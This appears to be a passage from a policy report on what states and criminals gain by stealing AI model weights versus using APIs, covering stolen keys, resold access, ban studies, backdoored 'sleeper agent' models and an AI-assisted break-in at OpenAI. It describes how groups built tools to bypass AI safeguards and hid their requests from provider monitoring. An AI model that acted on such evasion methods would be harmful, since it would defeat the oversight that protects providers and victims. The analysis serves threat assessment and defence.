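Anyone who sees an intercepted message learns that the service can read the sender's messages. If the sender finds out, they can change how they communicate. In 1927, for example, the British government quoted decoded Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviets switched to one-time pads, an encryption method nobody can break if its users follow the rules, and Britain lost one of its best sources.

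The public evidence that services use AI to sort intelligence comes from lawful American systems. Michael told Defense One that a machine could "synthesize a lot more intelligence" than a human analyst. Scientific American describes Claude turning large amounts of unstructured data into readable reports. Neither account mentions intercepts, but processing them is an obvious use for such a tool.

A stolen model would probably do this work only somewhat better than a free one. Suppose a service collects a million messages a day and 100 of them matter. A free model that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest leaves analysts with 80 useful messages among about 10,000 false alarms. A stolen model that catches 90% and wrongly flags 0.5% leaves them with 90 useful messages among about 5,000 false alarms. The stolen model finds ten more useful messages and halves the analysts' reading,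 but the free model already filters out about 99% of what the service collects.

Intelligence services need to choose targets in secret because an adversary who saw the list of people to recruit or buildings to strike would know what to protect. There is less evidence that models choose targets. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military's Claude worked more like a chatbot than an agent and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. It could have informed a decision but not carried one out. A better model can't make up for poor sources, because it can only rank the targets in the files it receives.

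An intelligence service that uses a foreign company's API to find a new software flaw may lose the use of that flaw almost immediately, because the company can read the exchange and tell the software's maker. Some state hackers accept a similar risk, such as the suspected Russian group GTG-20006, which ran live break-ins through Claude. But the service may have more to lose, because an unknown flaw in common software may give it a way into thousands of networks, while exposing a break-in may end only one operation.

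There is better evidence that intelligence services want models for this work. The California court order cites press reports from around April 2026 that the NSA, the American agency that intercepts foreign communications, had begun deploying Mythos. The government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk only weeks earlier. But the NSA also protects American systems and may have wanted the model for defence.

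A state that wants to speed up its own AI research has another reason to avoid foreign providers, because they are often competitors. Anthropic could see Alibaba's research plans in its own logs, and it restricted some of Fable 5's help with developing advanced models. A stolen copy could write code and run experiments without either problem.

A secret copy of the weights could also be a better teacher for distillation. Through an API, a distiller usually gets only the token the model outputs at each step. A distiller with the weights can get the model's probability for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 or more. If the teacher gives "Paris" 70%, "Lyon" 20% and "Rome" 5%, the student can be trained on all of these probabilities instead of only the output token.

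The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* calls this the "take and transfer" approach. It predicts that Chinese developers could use it to get around American limits on chip exports, because the smaller models they trained would need fewer chips. The campaigns against American APIs are good evidence that Chinese companies want such training material, but not that anyone has obtained it by stealing weights.

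### Models that are not for sale

A foreign intelligence service could not have bought access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, when Anthropic gave access to about 40 companies. But Anthropic briefed American officials before it let outsiders use the model, and later gave government partners access.

Fable 5, a model of the same class, went on sale nine weeks later, but its classifiers blocked much of the hacking work an intelligence service would want it to do. It is doubtful that the open-weight GLM-5.3 later matched Mythos Preview at hacking. Even if it did, a thief who took Mythos Preview in April would have been about five months ahead of anyone relying on free models.

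Events in December 2026 suggest that some unreleased models could be worth much more than that. On 2 December the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some of the encryption already in use. They said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA named neither the companies nor the affected methods (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet.

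The companies have not said which mathematics is involved, but RSA, an old and still common method, illustrates what a weakness could do. Its user multiplies two secret prime numbers and publishes the result. Anyone can multiply 61 by 53 to get 3,233 and, with some patience, work back from 3,233 to 61 and 53. When the published number has 617 digits, a common size, nobody has publicly shown a way to recover the primes in a useful time with today's computers. Someone who found one could decrypt messages that depend on those primes. RSA is only an example and may not be the method at risk. The NSA's guidance even suggests a larger version of it as a stopgap.

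*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei also reports that some unnamed intelligence officials fear China could steal the work, though their fear is not evidence that China has tried.

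Such a theft could stay valuable for an unusually long time, because new encryption can't protect a message that someone has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. If a foreign ministry changes its encryption at the end of 2027 and its cables stay sensitive for ten years, a service that records the cables in 2027 and learns to decrypt them in 2032 can read them while they are still sensitive for about five more years. Many organisations will take longer to change. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that American and British authorities aim to upgrade by the start of 2031.

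For this purpose, a thief might prefer the researchers' notes to the weights. A limit on outgoing data that makes the weights take weeks to copy would barely delay a one-megabyte document. The weights would still be useful, because the thief could use them to look for the same weakness and others. But the advantage might not last. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

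The American government gets some of the benefit of unreleased models because the developers are American. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines these models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A foreign intelligence service has to build an equivalent model, steal a copy or wait for the release.

### Why a service might leave the weights alone

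The strongest reason to doubt the value of a stolen model is a good supplier at home. A domestic developer can run a model on the service's own network, train out its refusals, adapt it to secret work and deliver new versions. The developer of a stolen model provides the thief with none of this help. China's intelligence services can turn to several capable domestic developers, and Anthropic has argued that Chinese law can compel companies to cooperate. If the best domestic model is six months behind the stolen one, the thief gains only a six-month lead, and the stolen copy starts to become outdated immediately.

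The consequences of being caught vary between countries. After the SolarWinds hack, the United States expelled ten Russian diplomats and imposed new sanctions. Russia is now under far heavier sanctions, so another round would probably deter it less. A close American ally could lose access to shared intelligence worth more than any model. Prosecutions don't seem to have stopped Chinese industrial espionage, which costs American companies nearly $600 billion a year, according to an FBI estimate cited by The Cipher Brief. Any such figure is rough, but it suggests that many thieves consider the legal risk acceptable.

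A service also has to consider whether someone has tampered with the weights. The Cipher Brief describes "sleeper agent" models, which researchers trained to behave well in tests and badly later. A developer could in principle train a model to write subtly unsafe code whenever it sees a particular phrase. If the phrase is six words long and each word comes from a list of 10,000, there are 10²⁴ possibilities. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 32 billion years.

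The danger is smaller for weights that a developer uses to serve paying customers, since a planted fault would be in the product too. A thief has less reassurance about an unreleased model. A thief can reduce the risk by running the copy on an isolated network, where it can't send anything out, and by checking important answers with another model. Michael complained that Claude was a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. That worry applies better to a thief, who can't question the developer or sue if something goes wrong.

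Finally, a service may be able to steal what it wants more directly. Someone compromised OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and exposed details of how its AI systems worked, according to The Cipher Brief. A service looking for software flaws could try to steal a company's list of unfixed bugs. One that wants to know what foreign officials are planning could try to steal a provider's query logs, which might be more useful to it than the weights.

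### Which countries would gain most

| Country | Best alternative to stealing an American model | What theft could add |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Private copies and early access | Almost nothing |
| China | Domestic models some months behind | A lead in hacking, and help with AI research |
| Russia | Open-weight models, or American ones through false accounts | Better hacking, and privacy for operations in Ukraine |
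| Britain or France | API access, open-weight models and, in France, Mistral | Independence from American decisions, at great risk to the alliance |
| A small state with few chips | API access or smaller open-weight models | Little, unless it can find the computers and staff |

For tasks such as sorting messages or choosing targets, a stolen model should help Russian intelligence services about as much as Chinese ones, even though Russia's AI industry is weaker. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so services in both countries can already use much the same models for free.

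China has companies with the engineers and data to use a stolen model for AI research. They could use it to train better models, and each improvement could help with the next. Russia has fewer such companies and would probably gain mostly from running the copy. China therefore probably has more to gain overall, especially from an unreleased model that is good at AI research, though Russia may have less to lose if caught.

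## What criminals gain and why API access usually suffices

A criminal group can usually get what it wants from a leading AI model by paying for an account or using someone else's. Stealing the weights would be much harder, and the group would then have to find computers to run them. The group also needs the model for less time than an intelligence service does, because many crimes are over within days.

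### How criminals get access

Criminals open ordinary accounts, steal other customers' API keys, buy access from resellers, or download open-weight models. Companies accidentally leave keys in public code, phone apps and websites, and criminals collect them with automated searches, according to Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search them for keys and passwords.

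A criminal with a stolen API key can sell it, run up a bill that the victim pays, and conceal their identity because the provider logs their requests under the victim's name. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks, using only stolen keys for AI access. They rotated between the keys so that their requests blended in with the real owners' requests.

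Microsoft has brought a case against a group it calls Storm-2139, which resold access to AI services. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes three layers in the group. Some members built tools to bypass the services' safeguards. Others sold access through stolen customer keys, often in several price tiers. The buyers mostly made sexual images, many of them of celebrities. An email to Microsoft's lawyers described a server with more than 3,500 users, but the figure is doubtful because suspected members were sending such emails to blame each other. The group also seems to have used other companies' services, since Microsoft's proposed amended complaint links one defendant to what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

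Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and a federal court in Virginia let it seize a website that the group relied on. Two months later Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and it was preparing to refer members of the group to police in several countries. The suit is civil, and Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists it as a trademark case, so the defendants can lose money and websites but can't be sent to prison without a separate criminal case.

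Access to AI models costs criminals little compared with what a successful break-in can earn. According to 张 in *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, the security firm ThreatDown found criminals selling AI accounts like those of professional security researchers for $800 and up. If these include models that a provider reserves for vetted professionals, a criminal can get round an identity check for roughly $800. Chatbots made for criminals cost less. In late 2025, researchers at Palo Alto Networks found one called WormGPT 4 on sale for $50 a month.

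| Route | What the criminal pays | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | The normal fee | The requests, under a name that may be false |
| Stolen key | Nothing for use | The requests, under the victim's name |
| Resold access | The reseller's price | The requests, under the reseller's or a victim's name |
| Open-weight model | The cost of chips | Nothing |

Buyers can also become victims. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and installed software that stole their real Claude logins. It then sold the logins to other resellers.

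### What Anthropic learned from 832 banned accounts

The largest published study of how hackers use one company's models comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match the user's activity to MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, so the sample probably excludes people banned after two or three requests.

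Most of the users wanted help preparing an attack. Of the 832, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to write malware, and 84% sought help avoiding detection. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or moving from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Open-weight models can also write malware, so a criminal who loses access to Claude can get much of this help elsewhere.

Guru and colleagues also scored each user's risk from 0 to 100. The user's intent, skill and evasion counted for up to 35 points, how much the model could contribute for up to 35, and actual or possible harm for up to 30. The share of users scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Users were asking for more help with live break-ins, such as finding valid accounts inside a network.

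Some of that rise may come from better detection, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. The scoring method could also contribute, because it gives extra points for using Claude through an API or a coding tool such as Claude Code. If more users switched to the API or coding tools during the year, the average score would rise even if their intentions stayed the same. But users of chat, the API and coding tools had statistically indistinguishable levels of risk, so this is probably not the main cause.

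The sample can't show how common criminal use is, because Anthropic bans millions of accounts for many reasons and picked these 832 for their detail. The published results also don't separate criminals from state hackers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that more capable attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid its monitoring. The study is therefore better evidence of what criminals do with Claude than of what they would do with a private copy.

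### Crimes that finish before the ban

In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and demanded ransoms, some of more than $500,000. One ransom of that size could buy hundreds of replacement accounts, even at $800 each.

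The September 2026 report describes faster thefts by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. They broke into one software company and copied its data in bulk within hours. In another case they went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They also reached systems holding tens of millions of airline passengers' records and took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Anthropic banned the accounts but could not recover the data.

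A ban hurts an intelligence service more than it hurts criminals, because the service may want to use the model on the same subject for years. By the earlier arithmetic, an account with a 20% monthly chance of a ban lasts five months on average, far longer than any of these thefts took. The ShinyHunters affiliates also switched to victims' AI keys when they found them, and used one for roughly three weeks.

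Criminals don't need the strongest model for this kind of crime. They stole millions of people's records without Fable or Mythos. Anthropic found hacking only with the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in the period its report covers. The safeguards on Fable and Mythos may have kept criminals away, and neither model was on general sale before June 2026.

The other obstacle to using stolen weights is getting enough chips to run the model. A group with a stolen API key doesn't need its own, because the model runs on the provider's chips. Suppose a model's file is two terabytes and each chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, as Nvidia's H200 does. The weights alone would fill 15 chips, so a group would have to rent two eight-chip servers. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, the 16 chips would cost about $35,000 a month. A group with control of a victim's cloud account could charge the chips to the victim,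 but a bill that size would soon attract attention.

Safeguards probably hinder criminals more than bans do. A classifier that blocks a request during a break-in makes the criminal rephrase it, do that step by hand or switch to another model. A stolen copy would remove this obstacle, but so would an open-weight model, usually at a lower cost.

### Whether query logs deter criminals

A state whose requests become public loses secrets and some reputation, but a criminal can go to prison. If providers' logs often led to arrests, criminals would have a good reason to want their own copy of a model, where nobody else could read their requests.

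Prosecutors use chatbot records. In October 2025, US prosecutors charged a man with starting what became the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. Their evidence included an image of a burning city that he had asked ChatGPT to make months before the fire. He denied the charge. The same year, US investigators obtained a warrant for the ChatGPT records of a user suspected of running child abuse sites, but they had already identified the user by other means.

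Neither of those cases involved hacking. A Tokyo court convicted a man in 2024 of creating malware with the help of chatbots, but police had reportedly found the program while investigating him for something else. In all three cases, investigators had other ways to find the suspect, and the records were more useful for showing intent. Prosecutions of hackers that began with an AI provider's logs seem to be rare. However, police don't always reveal how an investigation started, and Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities.

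Logs can contain enough to identify someone. Anthropic worked out that two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking team were undergraduates studying computing in Hunan province, and that one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company. Criminals make similar mistakes. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed their server's address and several of the credentials used to run their operation.

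Identifying a criminal doesn't guarantee an arrest, however. Russia, for example, doesn't extradite its citizens. If the criminal used a stolen key, it also leads investigators to its owner first, and they then have to trace the criminal through internet addresses that may belong to a reseller or a hacked computer.

Microsoft believes its lawsuit had a "powerful deterrent impact" on Storm-2139. Members panicked, speculating about who the unnamed defendants were, posting personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and informing on each other. But their panic doesn't show that the lawsuit deterred them. It doesn't seem to have deterred many others either, since Anthropic described a flourishing trade in stolen AI keys eighteen months later.

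Even a criminal who fears the provider's log has little reason to steal weights. Suppose a group's members would together pay $5 million to stay out of prison. Renting chips for a private copy at $35,000 a month would be worthwhile only if the log added at least 0.7 percentage points a month to their chance of arrest. Even then, they could avoid the log by downloading an open-weight model, without breaking into an AI company and attracting the investigators who would follow such a theft.

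### When a criminal would still want the weights

A criminal might steal weights to sell them to a state, extort the developer or publish them. A thief with these aims needs few chips or none, so the main practical objection to theft, that running the model takes many chips, doesn't apply.

Selling the weights could bring in by far the most money. To prove that the file is genuine, the seller could run it briefly on rented chips and let the buyer compare its answers with those from the developer's API. That test wouldn't work for an unreleased model, which would probably be worth more. If the buyer is an intelligence service, the seller also has to trust it to pay instead of taking the file. And a state that wants the weights badly enough can use its own hackers, who are probably better at stealing them.

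Extorting an AI developer would differ little from what data thieves already do. One Russian-speaking criminal took about 26 gigabytes from a single victim and hoped to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, from the victim or by selling the data. An AI developer would have much more to lose. The thief could prove the theft by sending a small part of the weights for the developer to check against its own copy. But the developer couldn't confirm that the thief had deleted every copy, so paying might only delay the harm. The thief would also give up the secrecy that makes a stolen copy most useful. Customers' conversations might be a better target, because leaking them would embarrass the company and they are probably easier to copy than terabytes of weights.

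Publishing stolen weights would suit a hacktivist more than a gang, because it earns no money, but it could greatly help other criminals. If someone published a leading model's weights, small hosting companies could run the model and sell its answers cheaply, as they already do with open-weight models. Ordinary criminals could then use the model without stealing anything or renting chips. This is probably the most likely way they would come to use stolen weights.

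At least one criminal, the Russian-speaking extortionist, has already tried to reach a model that customers can't buy, an unreleased version of Claude. The attacker tried more than a dozen methods, including attacks on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Every attempt to reach the model failed, although the attacker did steal one AI vendor's API keys. Anthropic describes the goal as access to the model, which suggests that even this attacker may not have been after the weights.

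### Whether AI is closing the gap between criminals and states

Anthropic argues that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state hackers and individuals. If Anthropic is right, more criminals could soon attempt thefts that only states could manage before, including thefts of model weights.

There is good evidence that AI lets small groups do more. In one supply-chain attack, ShinyHunters affiliates copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. The team that included the undergraduates found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in one month. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users in its sample used an average of about 16 techniques, compared with about 20 for the most skilled.

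A count of techniques doesn't measure how well someone used them. CyberScoop lists the undergraduates among the small actors in Anthropic's report, yet one had interned at a security company, and Anthropic describes their work as espionage. Anthropic's published cases aren't typical, so they may also overstate how much most criminals have progressed.

States keep advantages that a model can't provide, such as patience, money, human agents and protection from arrest. The suspected Russian group GTG-20006 broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests connected with Ukraine. A gang looking for quick money has little reason to take such a slow route to a few people.

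A July 2026 break-in at OpenAI shows how far a small team can now get. Three researchers from Hacktron AI, which CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes as a small security firm in India, used Claude to get into the company's systems. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the work took less than 72 hours. The researchers reached OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and, through one of them, the company's main private code repository. They proposed one harmless change to prove they had access, then stopped and told OpenAI. The story became public in September.

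凤凰网's *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that people familiar with the repository said it holds OpenAI's algorithmic secrets but should not contain model weights. The researchers said they had not examined the source code. OpenAI's review found "limited" reads of code changes and of information about the repository. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) adds that OpenAI fixed the flaws and cancelled the affected logins.

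The researchers stopped, so nobody knows whether they could have reached the weights. The intruder who got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its AI, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

The choice of model made a difference. According to 张, the researchers first used a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic offers only to qualified security professionals, and it failed at an important step. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day Claude had succeeded. Hacktron's chief technology officer, Mohan Pedhapati, described the team as three ordinary people with subscriptions to Claude and OpenAI's Codex, though they were professionals who knew where to look. Still, Joshua Saxe, of the security firm Abundant Security, said that until last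 year only a few thousand experts could have found flaws like these, and that AI agents are now spreading the ability to less skilled people.

This is worrying for developers whose security is at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. If AI gives a syndicate some of the abilities of a state hacking team, the same defences will stop fewer syndicates. OpenAI has responded to this break-in and the Hugging Face incident by moving a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work.

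The case also suggests that a criminal who wants something to sell might steal code rather than weights. A code repository is normally much smaller than a leading model's weights, and many employees need access to it every day. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 for reporting the flaws. A rival developer or a foreign government might have paid far more for the repository's contents.
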